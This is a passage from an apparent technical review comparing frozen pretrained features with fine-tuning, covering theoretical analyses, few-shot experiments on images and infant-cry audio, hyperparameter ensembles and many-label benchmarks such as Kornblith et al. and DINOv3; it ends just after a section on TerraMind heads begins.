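With moderate noise, fitting every label gains nothing, while stopping about halfway removes a quarter of the error. With heavy noise, moving about 9% of the way is best, but the gain is tiny. These figures are only a rough guide because real gradient descent moves fastest in the directions in which the inputs vary most, rather than in a straight line.

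Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, applied early-stopping theory to transformers to explain why practitioners usually fine-tune language models for only two to five passes over the data. Their stopping time depends on the noise level and on the distance between the pre-trained function and the target function. If training stops then, the squared error falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of target examples.

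The proof works because a sufficiently wide network changes so little during fine-tuning that its output is almost a linear function of the change in its weights. This makes the problem similar to the regression above. The proof also assumes a regression task, a simplified transformer and a target function that the linear approximation can reach from the pre-trained one.

The examples also assume that the pre-trained network already performs reasonably on the target task, as when a network trained on one hospital's scans is used at another. A task with new classes needs a new head, and a randomly initialised head puts the starting point far from any good solution, which is another reason to train the head before the backbone.

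### Which distance matters

Plain distance between weights is a good measure only when the inputs vary equally in all directions. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021) studied linear regression with uneven inputs, assuming perfect pre-training and no noise. They simulated 1,000-dimensional inputs whose variance was five times as large in 50 directions as in the rest, and compared two target tasks at the same distance from the source task. The source and target weights differed only in the 50 high-variance directions for one task, and only in the low-variance directions for the other.

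With very few examples, a difference in the weak directions did less damage than one in the strong directions, because the weak directions contribute little to the answer. With more examples, it did more damage, because training quickly corrected the difference in the strong directions, bringing the error to zero well before 1,000 examples.

Shachaf and colleagues then fine-tuned linear models between pairs of handwritten-digit tasks, for example from distinguishing 2 and 3 to distinguishing 5 and 6. With 15 training images, plain squared distance accounted for 68% of the variation in results between pairs, and a measure that also used the spread of the inputs accounted for 89%. They also found that in a very deep linear network, a difference in overall scale between the source and target weights has little effect, so a target task that is the source task multiplied by a constant is much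 closer than the plain distance suggests.

A further complication appears when the target task reuses the source features only approximately. Chua, Lei and Lee (2021), in *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning*, modelled each task as a shared k-dimensional part plus a small correction of its own, with length at most δ. They used *meta-learning*, which trains on many source tasks with the aim of making the network easy to adapt. With enough source data, the target error is at most about

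σ²k/n + σδ · √(V/n)

where V is the total variance of the inputs. The first term is the cost of the head, as for a frozen network. The second is the cost of adapting the representation, and it shrinks with the size of the correction.

They also constructed a case in which conventional pre-training fails. The part shared across tasks lies in directions where the inputs vary little, while each task's corrections lie in directions where the inputs vary a lot. Pre-training with one fixed representation for all tasks reduces its error most by capturing the corrections, so it misses the shared part entirely, even with unlimited source data. In the worst case, any method that builds on this representation does no better than ignoring the source tasks, even if it also learns the new task's correction. Pre-training that allows for each task's correction avoids this failure.

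The result concerns how to pre-train a network for later adaptation, and it does not show that fine-tuning an ordinary pre-trained network beats freezing it. The guarantee for linear representations also requires more target labels than input dimensions, so it does not cover cases with few labels, where overfitting is most severe.

### When fine-tuning changes the features

Except for deep linear networks, the fine-tuning calculations above assume that training adjusts only the weights on fixed features. Real networks also change their features, and the simplest model in which this happens is the *diagonal linear network*. It multiplies each input by two trainable weights, u and v, so the effective weight of input i is uᵢvᵢ. It can express only linear functions, but gradient descent on u and v behaves differently from gradient descent on a single weight per input. When uᵢ and vᵢ are both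 near zero, their product changes slowly, because the gradient for each is multiplied by the other. Training from small initial weights therefore tends to find solutions that use few inputs.

Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, considered a target task in which only s of the d inputs matter. Pre-training has already found most of them, and m are missing or have the wrong sign. Without noise, and if pre-training has not picked up any irrelevant inputs, fine-tuning recovers the exact solution with a number of examples on the order of

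s + m · log d

With d = 10,000, s = 50 and m = 5, and ignoring constants, the formula gives about 96 examples with pre-training. Without pre-training, the network starts with none of the relevant inputs, so m = s and the formula gives about 510. Training updates all 20,000 weights in both cases.

Pre-training helps here by giving relevant inputs weights of the right sign, even if those weights are far from their target values. Fine-tuning can then make such a weight ten times as large with almost no extra examples. A weight with the wrong sign requires as many extra examples as a missing one. Each irrelevant input that pre-training has wrongly picked up also adds one to the number of examples needed, up to a constant factor.

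When the answers are noisy, training to the end overfits again. Declèves and colleagues showed that if the relevant weights are large enough and training stops at the right moment, fine-tuning finds all the relevant inputs before it adds any new irrelevant ones. However, it may keep irrelevant inputs from pre-training, even with more data. The noisy result requires more examples than the clean one, by an extra term of m², which they suspect reflects a weakness in their proof rather than a real need for more data. All their results assume independent Gaussian inputs and weights whose two factors start almost equal in size.

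Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) studied when fine-tuning both keeps the pre-trained features and improves on them, using the same kind of network, in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They reset the output weights before fine-tuning, much as a practitioner replaces the head. The result depends on the size of the initial weights before pre-training. With some settings, fine-tuning relies on the pre-trained features but barely changes them, as in the linear calculations, while with others it learns new features but gains nothing from pre-training.

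They found a trade-off between the two tendencies and an intermediate range where both are present. This range is best when the target task needs only some of the features learned in pre-training, and starting the earlier layer with smaller weights than the later one helps to reach it. The initial scale of the weights also affected accuracy after fine-tuning in experiments with ResNets on photographs and street-number images, and with small transformers on arithmetic. Two networks with equal accuracy on the source task can therefore respond differently to fine-tuning, and their parameter counts would not predict the difference.

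### What the linear models leave out

Most of these calculations measure squared error, but most applications count wrong classifications. If the classes are far apart, a misfit of 0.2 may barely reduce accuracy, because the right class can still score highest when the scores are somewhat wrong. The calculations also use test examples from the same source as the training examples. When the inputs shift, the directions that training leaves unchanged matter more, and that case needs a separate analysis.

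The models omit several practical details that affect overfitting, including image augmentation, drifting normalisation statistics and the loss of fit between layers that Yosinski and colleagues measured. They also assume that the frozen features were chosen before anyone saw the target data. A practitioner who tries several backbones or layers and keeps the best is slightly fitting the labels, which can overfit when there are few of them.

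In a real task, nobody knows the misfit b² or the distance to the target solution in advance, since both depend on the unknown best weights. The only way to estimate them is to train both versions and compare them on held-out examples. This is hardest when labels are few, because every example kept for testing is one fewer for training.

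## Few-shot experiments on images and sound

In the linear models, fine-tuning on few labels does little harm if the pre-trained weights start near a good solution and training stops early enough. Researchers in few-shot learning long assumed that it would do more harm in real networks. Nakamura and Harada (2019), in *Revisiting Fine-Tuning for Few-Shot Learning*, point out that ResNet-152 has about 60 million trainable parameters, while a 5-way 5-shot task has only 25 labelled images. Most of the experiments below contradict the assumption, but the benefit of fine-tuning varies with the task and with training settings that are hard to choose when labels are scarce.

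### Frozen features against meta-learning

For several years the leading few-shot methods relied on meta-learning, or practice on many source tasks. One round works like this:

1. Pick five source classes at random.
2. Give the network a few labelled images of each class.
3. Measure its error on other images of the same five classes.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that error.

After tens of thousands of practice rounds, the network receives a few labelled images of classes that were not in its training data. Some methods then classify a new image by comparing its features with those of the labelled images. Another method, MAML, takes a few gradient steps on these images, starting from weights that the practice rounds have made easy to adapt.

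In *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) compared four meta-learning methods with a simpler baseline. For the baseline, they trained a network on the source classes with ordinary supervised training, froze its backbone and trained a new linear head on the few labelled images. They call this last step "fine-tuning", although the backbone stays fixed. The main test was mini-ImageNet, which has 600 images for each of 100 ImageNet classes. The classes are split into 64 for pre-training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing.

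With a small four-layer network and five labelled images per class, the linear head reached 62.5% accuracy, and the meta-learning methods reached 62.7% to 66.6%. Replacing the linear head with one that scores each class by the angle between the image's feature vector and a vector for that class raised accuracy to 66.4%. Earlier comparisons had underrated frozen features, partly because the networks were pre-trained without image augmentation. Adding augmentation raised the linear head's accuracy from 54.5% to 62.5%.

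Chen and colleagues then tested a new task that was less like the old one, pre-training a ResNet-18 on mini-ImageNet and testing it on bird species. The linear head on frozen features was the most accurate, at 65.6%, while the meta-learning methods scored between 51.3% and 62.0%. The meta-learning methods probably did worse because they had been trained only on tasks from one dataset and barely adapted to a different one. Two of them improved markedly on the birds after extra adaptation, one with a new head on frozen features and the other, MAML, with 100 gradient updates. Tian and colleagues reported in 2020 that logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, also beat meta-learning when applied to the features of a conventionally trained network.

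These studies made frozen features the baseline to beat. They left open whether an ordinary pre-trained network would do better still if its backbone were also trained on the few labelled images.

### Training the whole network on 25 images

Nakamura and Harada tested this on the same bird task, with five classes and five labelled images of each. They tried a plain head, which was an ordinary linear layer, and a normalised head, which rescaled every feature vector and weight vector to length one. The normalised head's starting weights for each class were the average features of that class's labelled images.

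| Backbone | Plain head, backbone frozen | Plain head, whole network trained | Normalised head, backbone frozen | Normalised head, whole network trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 65.5% | 68.7% | 60.3% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 66.6% | 71.4% | 60.2% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 67.8% | 69.3% | 61.5% | 74.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 66.4% | 65.3% | 60.9% | 72.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 68.3% | 66.9% | 61.6% | 73.6% |

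The gain from training the whole network instead of freezing the backbone depends on the head. With a normalised head, the gain is 11 to 13 points, but that head is a poor choice for a frozen backbone. With a plain head, training the whole network helps the three smaller networks and slightly hurts the two largest. When each method uses the head that suits it, which is a fairer comparison, whole-network training leads by 5 to 7 points for every backbone.

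When each class had one labelled image and the new classes came from mini-ImageNet itself, no amount of fine-tuning raised the accuracy of any of the five ResNets on the validation classes, so Nakamura and Harada kept the starting weights. A sixth network, VGG-16, did gain from training, but on full-size images its accuracy was higher when only the head was trained (60.9%) than when the whole network was trained (59.4%).

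They also found that the learning rate largely determined whether fine-tuning worked. With rates of 0.01 and 0.001, accuracy on validation classes jumped up and down during training. With 0.0001, a tenth of the pre-training rate, it rose steadily.

### Twenty-five pre-trained networks on one footing

Nakamura and Harada pre-trained their networks only on mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes. In a much broader comparison, *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023) adapted 25 pre-trained networks, from four-layer ones to large transformers, with the same set of methods. The tasks came from Meta-Dataset, a collection of ten image datasets that includes handwritten characters, aircraft, fungi, traffic signs and quick drawings. They left out ImageNet, because many of the networks had trained on it, and drew 2,000 tasks from each of the other nine.

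Each task had five classes. The table gives the average accuracy of logistic regression on frozen features and of full fine-tuning for five of the networks. DINO is a method of pre-training on unlabelled images, and CLIP is an OpenAI network trained to match 400 million images with their captions. ViT-B is a mid-sized image transformer.

| Pre-trained network | Frozen, 5 images per class | Fine-tuned, 5 images per class | Frozen, 1 image per class | Fine-tuned, 1 image per class |
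|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-12, mini-ImageNet labels | 67.1% | 74.9% | 51.6% | 54.7% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 79.6% | 84.9% | 62.9% | 65.9% |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 78.7% | 83.2% | 61.6% | 63.6% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet labels | 81.1% | 88.5% | 67.6% | 72.1% |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 83.2% | 90.3% | 69.1% | 75.0% |

Full fine-tuning beat every frozen-feature method for all 25 networks tested with five images per class and all 21 tested with one. It also beat the methods that train only part of a network in every case but one. The one-image result is more surprising because a 5-way 1-shot task contains five labelled images in total.

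Part of fine-tuning's advantage over frozen features came from the choice of classifier head. On frozen features, a head that scores classes by angle did better than logistic regression, reaching 84.2% with CLIP and 81.5% with the supervised ResNet-50. Fine-tuning with five images per class beat this head by 6.1 points for CLIP and 3.4 points for the ResNet-50, compared with 7.0 and 5.3 points over logistic regression.

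#### Ways, shots and distance

To see when fine-tuning helps, Luo and colleagues used the same backbone, pre-trained on mini-ImageNet, on different tasks. The familiar task used new ImageNet classes, and the unfamiliar one used Quick Draw, a collection of doodles. On new ImageNet classes with one or five images each, fine-tuning was not clearly better than the frozen methods. Its advantage grew as they added classes or images, and was larger on the doodles.

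The number of classes and the number of images per class mattered mainly through their product, the total number of labelled images. Fine-tuning had about the same relative advantage over a simple frozen method with ten classes of five images as with five classes of ten. The frozen method assigns each new image to the class with the nearest average features. This agrees with the linear models, in which the total number of labels determines how much of the remaining error training can remove.

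The frozen methods levelled off more slowly than one might expect from those models. On logarithmic axes, the error of logistic regression fell in a nearly straight line as the number of images per class rose, even though the backbone was trained on only 64 classes. The frozen features must therefore have been good enough for a linear classifier to keep improving over the range tested, though fine-tuning improved faster.

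On mini-ImageNet's own test classes, the advantage nearly disappeared. With five images per class, a ResNet-12 with ordinary supervised pre-training reached 80.0% with logistic regression and 80.8% with fine-tuning. With one image per class and the strongest pre-training method tested on these classes, logistic regression reached 66.2% and fine-tuning 65.9%, a difference well within the error margins.

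This helps to explain why two groups of researchers had come to opposite conclusions, each suited to its own benchmark. Those using mini-ImageNet, with 5 or 25 labelled images per task and new classes similar to the old, mostly kept the backbone frozen. Those using Meta-Dataset, where the standard tasks average about 90 to 425 labelled images depending on the dataset, had moved to adapting it.

The results also conflict with one recommendation in the Stanford table, which is to freeze the backbone when labels are few and the task is very different from the source. In these experiments, training the backbone helped most when the difference was large. Peters and colleagues had found the reverse for language tasks, where fine-tuning helped most on tasks close to the pre-training task.

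Fine-tuning took from several minutes to several hours per task, while logistic regression usually finished in under a second. Fine-tuning is therefore too slow for a system that has to learn a new class while a user waits.

### Ten datasets without a validation set

In 2023, Luo and colleagues chose training settings by searching on labelled validation data, which a practitioner with 25 labelled images would not have. In March 2026, Xu Luo and a partly different team introduced FewTrans, a benchmark designed to remove this advantage, in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They drew 600 tasks from each of ten datasets. Most tasks have between 2 and 15 classes, no class has more than 10 labelled images, and some classes have more images than others, as they would in practice.

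The comparison of methods, which includes LoRA, uses the image half of CLIP, in its base size.

| Dataset | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Gain of full fine-tuning over the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings of objects) | 72.1% | 73.1% | 73.8% | 1.0 |
| DTD (textures) | 76.7% | 79.9% | 80.7% | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs) | 83.7% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 4.3 |
| Flowers | 95.5% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 0.4 |
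| UCF-101 (frames from videos of actions) | 91.6% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 1.4 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 81.5% | 87.6% | 87.7% | 6.1 |
| Quick Draw (doodles) | 70.8% | 78.9% | 78.0% | 8.1 |
| Fungi (species) | 56.8% | 58.9% | 59.4% | 2.1 |
| Plant Disease (leaves) | 75.3% | 83.7% | 83.3% | 8.4 |
| Aircraft (models) | 68.0% | 70.7% | 71.0% | 2.7 |
| **Average** | 77.2% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 3.8 |

Fine-tuning scored higher than freezing on all ten datasets, but the margin varied widely. It gained 6 to 8 points on diseased leaves, doodles and satellite images, which look little like the ordinary web photographs that make up much of CLIP's training data. Flowers had little room to improve. Unfamiliar appearance cannot fully explain the differences, because sketches gained only one point. On Flowers, ImageNet-Sketch and Fungi, the two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap, so a practitioner with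 similar tasks would lose little by freezing.

LoRA and full fine-tuning practically tied. Of the other six partial methods, five did better than LoRA and one equalled it, and the best of the six scored 82.3%. In a separate comparison over 6,000 matched tasks, LoRA led full fine-tuning by 0.85 points, and the difference was statistically significant on four of the ten datasets. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that full fine-tuning consistently beat the partial methods. They support the weaker claim that training every parameter did not cause the expected overfitting.

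The choice of pre-trained network mattered more than the choice of method. With full fine-tuning, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet averaged 68.9%, while DINOv2-base, which Meta pre-trained without labels on 142 million images, averaged 85.3%. That 16-point gap is about four times the average gap between a probe and full fine-tuning.

#### How far the weights move

Luo and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning moves the weights of each transformer block. The length of the change was between 0.01 and 0.07 with full fine-tuning and between 0.4 and 1.0 with LoRA. With both methods, the later blocks changed more than the early ones. They argue that full fine-tuning avoids overfitting because it makes many tiny adjustments and stays close to the pre-trained weights.

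This matches the linear calculations, in which the starting point limits the damage. It explains the differences between methods less well, since LoRA moved the weights more than ten times as far as full fine-tuning did and scored slightly higher. Distance in weights is also a poor guide to how much the network's behaviour changes. Full fine-tuning changed the weights less than LoRA did but altered the features of the last layers more, as measured by similarity between feature sets.

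#### Classes without any labels

CLIP can classify images without labelled examples by comparing them with class names, so FewTrans can also test how well it recognises classes that were not used to adapt it. Luo and colleagues adapted CLIP to some classes of each dataset and tested it on the others. The unadapted network averaged 69.3% on these unseen classes. Fine-tuning both its image and text encoders raised the average to 71.3%, so training on one set of classes slightly improved recognition of others.

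Six methods that keep CLIP's weights fixed and learn only a few extra input vectors scored 64.4% to 68.7%, worse than CLIP with no adaptation. The learned inputs had become specialised to the old classes, so keeping the original weights did not guarantee good results on new ones.

### Where fine-tuning was unreliable

The clearest recent evidence on the other side comes from *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (Wu, 2026), which adapted wav2vec 2.0, a network pre-trained on unlabelled speech, to tell infants' cries of hunger from cries of pain. The scores are macro-F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that always picks the more common class scores 0.39 here. Wu ran each method with three random seeds, which set the random choices made in training.

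| Labelled clips per class | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning, learning rate 0.0001 | Fine-tuning with the first layers frozen, learning rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.10 | 0.41 ± 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.51 ± 0.19 | 0.58 ± 0.09 | 0.44 ± 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.68 ± 0.01 | 0.69 ± 0.02 | 0.62 ± 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.68 ± 0.04 | 0.59 ± 0.18 | 0.68 ± 0.03 |
| All (541 in total) | 0.74 | 0.45 ± 0.22 | 0.82 ± 0.02 |

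With all the data, the three runs of full fine-tuning scored 0.70, 0.38 and 0.27, and two of them did no better than always guessing the more common class. Overfitting should be least severe with the most labels, so a failure of training seems a more likely cause, since more data means more updates at a learning rate that was too high. After Wu froze the network's first layers, which are convolutional, and cut the learning rate to a tenth, fine-tuning gave the best result in the table and varied little between seeds.

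The same repair did not help when labels were scarce. With ten clips per class or fewer, the repaired fine-tuning scored below the probe. Wu checked this with repeated random draws of the labelled clips and a second probe, on a network given extra pre-training on unlabelled cries. The second probe beat the repaired fine-tuning by 0.14 with five clips per class and by 0.13 with ten, and the ordinary probe was at least as good as the second. With 50 clips per class, the second probe and fine-tuning did not differ significantly.

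These results have several limitations. With one or five clips per class, nearly all the scores are close to chance. Wu, the sole author, added the repaired version after seeing the first one fail, and ran the comparison on only one collection of recordings. An audit found 13 pairs of identical recordings split between its training and test data. Wu did not rerun the comparison without them, and a network that can memorise recordings may gain more from such duplicates than a probe does. Still, the table suggests that a probe can be the safer choice when the data is small and noisy and the learning rate is untested.

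Evidence from image networks in the same period is more favourable to training at least part of the backbone. Narasinghe and Thayasivam (2025), in *Adapting Multimodal Foundation Models for Few-Shot Learning*, adapted CoCa, a network pre-trained to match images with captions and to write captions, to all 100 classes of mini-ImageNet. They compared a linear probe with LoRA and did not try full fine-tuning. LoRA led by 4.7 points with three images per class (92.2% against 87.5%) and by about two points with 5, 10 or 20. The gap narrowed as labels increased, unlike in Luo and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because both methods were by then above 90% and had little left to gain.

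LoRA did overfit when Narasinghe and Thayasivam trained it on unaltered images. Training accuracy soon reached 100% while test accuracy stopped rising, and strong random alterations to the images raised test accuracy by 1 to 3 points. With five images per class, strong alterations lowered the probe's accuracy from 91.4% to 88.7%, presumably because frozen layers cannot learn to ignore them. A comparison that alters the images in the same way for both methods may therefore put one of them at a disadvantage.

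With one image per class, the best method needed no training. It combined the average image features of each class with CoCa's features for the class name and reached 87.4%, compared with 72.1% for the best probe. The dataset is small and its classes are familiar objects, so the result may not carry over to labels such as Latin names of fungi, which CLIP handles badly.

### Choosing settings without a validation set

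The results of fine-tuning depend on at least the learning rate of the backbone, the learning rate of the head and the number of epochs (passes over the training data). A practitioner with plenty of labels tries several values and keeps those that score best on held-out examples, but this is not possible with one labelled image per class, because holding that image out would leave none for training.

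One way round this is to reuse settings that worked well on another dataset. Luo and colleagues show why this is risky, using ten 1-shot tasks with the same network and the same dataset of satellite images. Across these tasks, the best number of epochs ranged from 15 to 40, and the best learning rate varied 25-fold for the backbone and 20-fold for the head. On one task, accuracy ran from around 20% to more than 60% depending on the settings, and raising either learning rate beyond the good region made the results erratic. The best number of epochs also differed between datasets. On average, it was 10 for recognising human actions and 50 for plant diseases.

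Cross-validation, the textbook alternative, splits the labelled examples into parts, trains on all but one, tests on the part left out and repeats until each part has been left out once. It cannot work with one image per class. With a few more, it tunes the settings for a smaller training set than the one finally used, since five-fold cross-validation on a 5-shot task trains on four images per class each time. Luo and colleagues found that settings chosen this way gave lower accuracy than the settings that worked best on average for the dataset, especially when there were few images.

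Their own solution, the *hyperparameter ensemble*, avoids choosing a single setting:

1. Find the settings that work best on average on a separate dataset.
2. Build a grid around them, with each learning rate also multiplied and divided by five and with three different numbers of epochs.
3. Adapt a fresh copy of the pre-trained network with every combination in the grid.
4. Average the copies' raw scores for each class and predict the class with the highest average.

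On 1-shot satellite tasks, nine combinations of learning rates gave accuracies between 42.5% and 71.0%, with a mean of 60.0%. Averaging the nine models' prediction scores gave 70.2%, close to the best combination, and did not require knowing which one was best. On aircraft tasks, where the nine had nearly equal accuracies, averaging gave 63.4%, compared with 61.9% for the best single combination.

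The second result suggests a small bias in favour of fine-tuning. Averaging the scores of several linear heads on the same frozen features is equivalent to using one linear head with averaged weights, so it can make a probe more stable but not more expressive. Averaging the scores of several fine-tuned networks combines different features, which often raises accuracy. Part of the 3.8-point gain on FewTrans may come from this, and reproducing that gain would require running every copy of the network on each new image. A single fine-tuned network would require less computation but might gain less.

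The choice of settings explains much of the old belief that fine-tuning must overfit. The Meta-Dataset paper reported severe overfitting in 2020. Luo and colleagues revisited that result in 2023 and found that it compared methods on different backbones and used one learning rate for the whole network. Searching for separate learning rates for the backbone and the head improved fine-tuning considerably, and the best rate for the backbone was usually much smaller. This fits the argument for protecting the backbone from a new head's early errors. Wu's failed runs with all 541 clips are probably another case of the same problem.

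Careful tuning still gave no gain in some cases, such as Nakamura and Harada's 1-shot tasks on mini-ImageNet, so poor settings do not explain those results. The new classes there resembled the old ones, and the backbone could learn little more from a handful of images. The average gain for CLIP was 3.8 points on FewTrans, compared with 7.0 in the 2023 study. The loss of the labelled validation data may account for some of this difference, but the two studies also used different datasets and numbers of images, so we cannot tell how much.

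Chance explains some of the remaining disagreement. On a single 1-shot satellite task, accuracy could plausibly fall anywhere from below 50% to above 80%, depending on which images were labelled. On FewTrans, an average over 600 tasks typically has a confidence interval of about one point either way, which implies that single-task results have a standard deviation of about 12 points. A study that averages three tasks, as many earlier ones did, would have an interval of roughly 14 points either way. Running both methods on the same three tasks removes some of this noise, but a difference of 4 or 5 points between a probe and a fine-tuned network would still be hard to detect.

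## Image tasks with many labels: how much fine-tuning adds

With thousands of labelled images instead of a handful, settings are easier to choose and results vary less from run to run. Fine-tuning then usually beats a linear probe, by anywhere from a fraction of a point to more than fifty points.

### Twelve datasets and sixteen networks

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared freezing with fine-tuning on 12 datasets of 2,040 to 75,750 training images. They pre-trained 16 convolutional networks on ImageNet. For each network and dataset, they trained logistic regression on the frozen features and also fine-tuned the whole network. For fine-tuning, they tried 56 combinations of learning rate and weight decay (a constant pull of the weights towards zero) and kept the one that did best on held-out images.

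Fine-tuning scored higher than freezing in 179 of the 192 pairings of network and dataset. The table shows the results for Inception v4, which had the highest fine-tuned accuracy on most of the datasets. It omits the twelfth dataset, VOC 2007, which is not scored by accuracy.

| Dataset | Training images | Linear probe | Fine-tuned | Share of the probe's errors that fine-tuning removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
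| Cars (make, model and year) | 8,144 | 64.2% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Flowers (species) | 2,040 | 93.0% | 98.5% | 78% |
| Aircraft (models) | 6,667 | 59.9% | 89.0% | 73% |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs, 10 classes) | 50,000 | 92.9% | 97.9% | 71% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 75,750 | 75.8% | 90.0% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 (tiny photographs, 100 classes) | 50,000 | 76.9% | 87.5% | 46% |
| Birdsnap (species) | 47,386 | 61.4% | 78.4% | 44% |
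| Caltech-101 (objects) | 3,060 | 93.7% | 94.9% | 20% |
| DTD (textures) | 3,760 | 74.6% | 78.1% | 14% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 19,850 | 63.9% | 66.4% | 7% |
| Pets (breeds of cat and dog) | 3,680 | 93.4% | 93.7% | 5% |

Fine-tuning tends to add less when ImageNet's classes already make the distinctions that the new task needs. This is a better guide to the ranking than dataset size, which explains little of it. SUN397 has more than twice as many images as the cars dataset, yet fine-tuning removed only 7% of the errors there, compared with 81% on cars. Most of the breeds in the pets dataset correspond directly to ImageNet classes, so the frozen features already separate them. ImageNet also contains 12,455 photographs of cars, more than the cars dataset, but it sorts them into only ten broad types, such as sports cars. A network can therefore train on thousands of ImageNet's car photographs without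 learning to tell one model year from the next.

On cars and aircraft, the same network trained from scratch reached 92.7% and 88.8%, almost as high as with fine-tuning. For cars, features learned from only 8,144 photographs therefore worked far better than frozen ImageNet features. Pre-training mostly saved time. Averaged over the datasets, fine-tuning came close to its best result in 26 epochs, while training from scratch took 444.

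Kornblith and colleagues trained the probe with the same random image augmentation as the fine-tuned networks, and fine-tuning still won in 188 of the 192 comparisons. A lack of augmentation therefore does not explain the probe's worse results.

Frozen features also depend more than fine-tuned ones on the details of pre-training. Four common choices in ImageNet training recipes, such as label smoothing (training the network to be slightly less than certain of the right class), changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a point. Together they lowered the probe's accuracy about as much as replacing the best of the 16 networks with the worst, but they mattered much less after fine-tuning. ImageNet accuracy predicted probe accuracy almost perfectly among networks trained with one recipe (a correlation of 0.99), but much less well among the publicly available versions, which used different recipes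 (0.37). Practitioners therefore cannot reliably judge a downloaded network's frozen features from its ImageNet accuracy.

### How many labels fine-tuning needs

Kornblith and colleagues also trained Inception v4 on small subsets of the datasets. The probe matched or beat fine-tuning with 47 to 800 labelled images in total, and fine-tuning did better with more. Five of the twelve datasets have about 100 classes, so 800 images is about eight per class for those datasets.

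Two features of this experiment probably favoured fine-tuning. The settings were chosen on a large validation set, which someone with only 800 labelled images would not have, and fine-tuning has more settings to get right. The experiment also used the public version of Inception v4, whose training recipe harms frozen features. Otherwise, the probe might have stayed ahead up to a larger number of labelled images. In Luo and colleagues' few-shot results, however, fine-tuned networks were ahead with only 25 images.

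A satellite task shows the gain growing with the number of labels. Schindlegger, Bounegta and colleagues (2026), in *Now We Know?*, studied two networks pre-trained on satellite data, TerraMind and THOR. One task was to outline areas burned by wildfires. The score is mean intersection over union (mIoU): the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the classes. A perfect outline scores 1. TerraMind's scores were:

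| Labelled images | Frozen backbone | Fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.004 |
| 51 | 0.779 | 0.802 | 0.023 |
| 130 | 0.807 | 0.842 | 0.035 |
| 262 | 0.815 | 0.862 | 0.047 |
| All (about 520) | 0.828 | 0.891 | 0.063 |

More labels do not guarantee that fine-tuning helps. On the same task with the same small subsets, fine-tuning THOR at its finest resolution changed the score by −0.018 to +0.009.

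### Frozen DINOv3 against fine-tuned systems

Pre-training has improved so much since 2018 that a simple classifier on a frozen modern network can beat a fully fine-tuned network from that year. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta network with 6.7 billion parameters, about 160 times as many as Inception v4, pre-trained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled web images. Linear probes on its frozen features averaged 93.0% over 12 small datasets of scenes, objects and textures. On Kornblith and colleagues' largely overlapping set of 12, Inception v4 averaged 77.9% with a linear probe and 87.9% after fine-tuning.

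Siméoni and colleagues also compared the frozen backbone with the best fine-tuned systems on harder tasks. In object detection, the system draws a box around each object and names it. In semantic segmentation, it assigns a class to every pixel. The table gives scores out of 100 on the standard benchmarks, COCO for detection and ADE20k for segmentation. Each system averaged its predictions over several image sizes.

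| System | Task | Backbone | Parameters trained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Detection | Frozen | 100 million | 66.1 |
| Perception Encoder (spatial version) | Detection | Fine-tuned | 2 billion | 66.0 |
| EVA-02 | Detection | Fine-tuned | 300 million | 65.9 |
| InternImage-G | Detection | Fine-tuned | 6 billion | 65.3 |
| DINOv3 | Segmentation | Frozen | 927 million | 63.0 |
| ONE-PEACE | Segmentation | Fine-tuned | 2.2 billion | 63.0 |
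| InternImage-H | Segmentation | Fine-tuned | 1.3 billion | 62.9 |
| BEIT3 | Segmentation | Fine-tuned | 1.6 billion | 62.8 |

The trained parts on top of DINOv3 are large. The segmentation decoder, which turns DINOv3's features into a labelled map, has nearly eleven times as many parameters as the base-size version of DINOv3. Siméoni and colleagues trained it on two other segmentation datasets with about 240,000 images before training it on the 20,000 training images of ADE20k. They also trained the detector on a larger dataset, Objects365, before COCO. A smaller version of DINOv3 that performs about as well as the full one scored only 54.8 on ADE20k with lightweight heads. The large decoder and its extra training data therefore probably account for much of the gap between this score and 63.0.

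Frozen DINOv3 also did well at estimating depth from a single photograph. Its average error was 4.3% on indoor scenes from the NYUv2 dataset, compared with 4.4% for Depth Anything V2, which fine-tunes the older DINOv2. On the ETH3D dataset, the errors were 5.4% and 13.1% respectively.

These comparisons all involve different backbones, and DINOv3's is larger than any of its rivals'. They show that good enough pre-training can make up for freezing, but they do not measure how much DINOv3 itself would gain from fine-tuning. Measuring that requires comparing the same network frozen and fine-tuned. Siméoni and colleagues did follow VGGT's original recipe and fine-tune the backbone when they put a smaller DINOv3 into VGGT, a system that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs.

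### What a larger head can replace

Schindlegger and colleagues tested a small version of TerraMind both frozen and fine-tuned, with two heads. The linear head read only the last layer, while UperNet combined features from four layers at several scales. The scores are mIoU.

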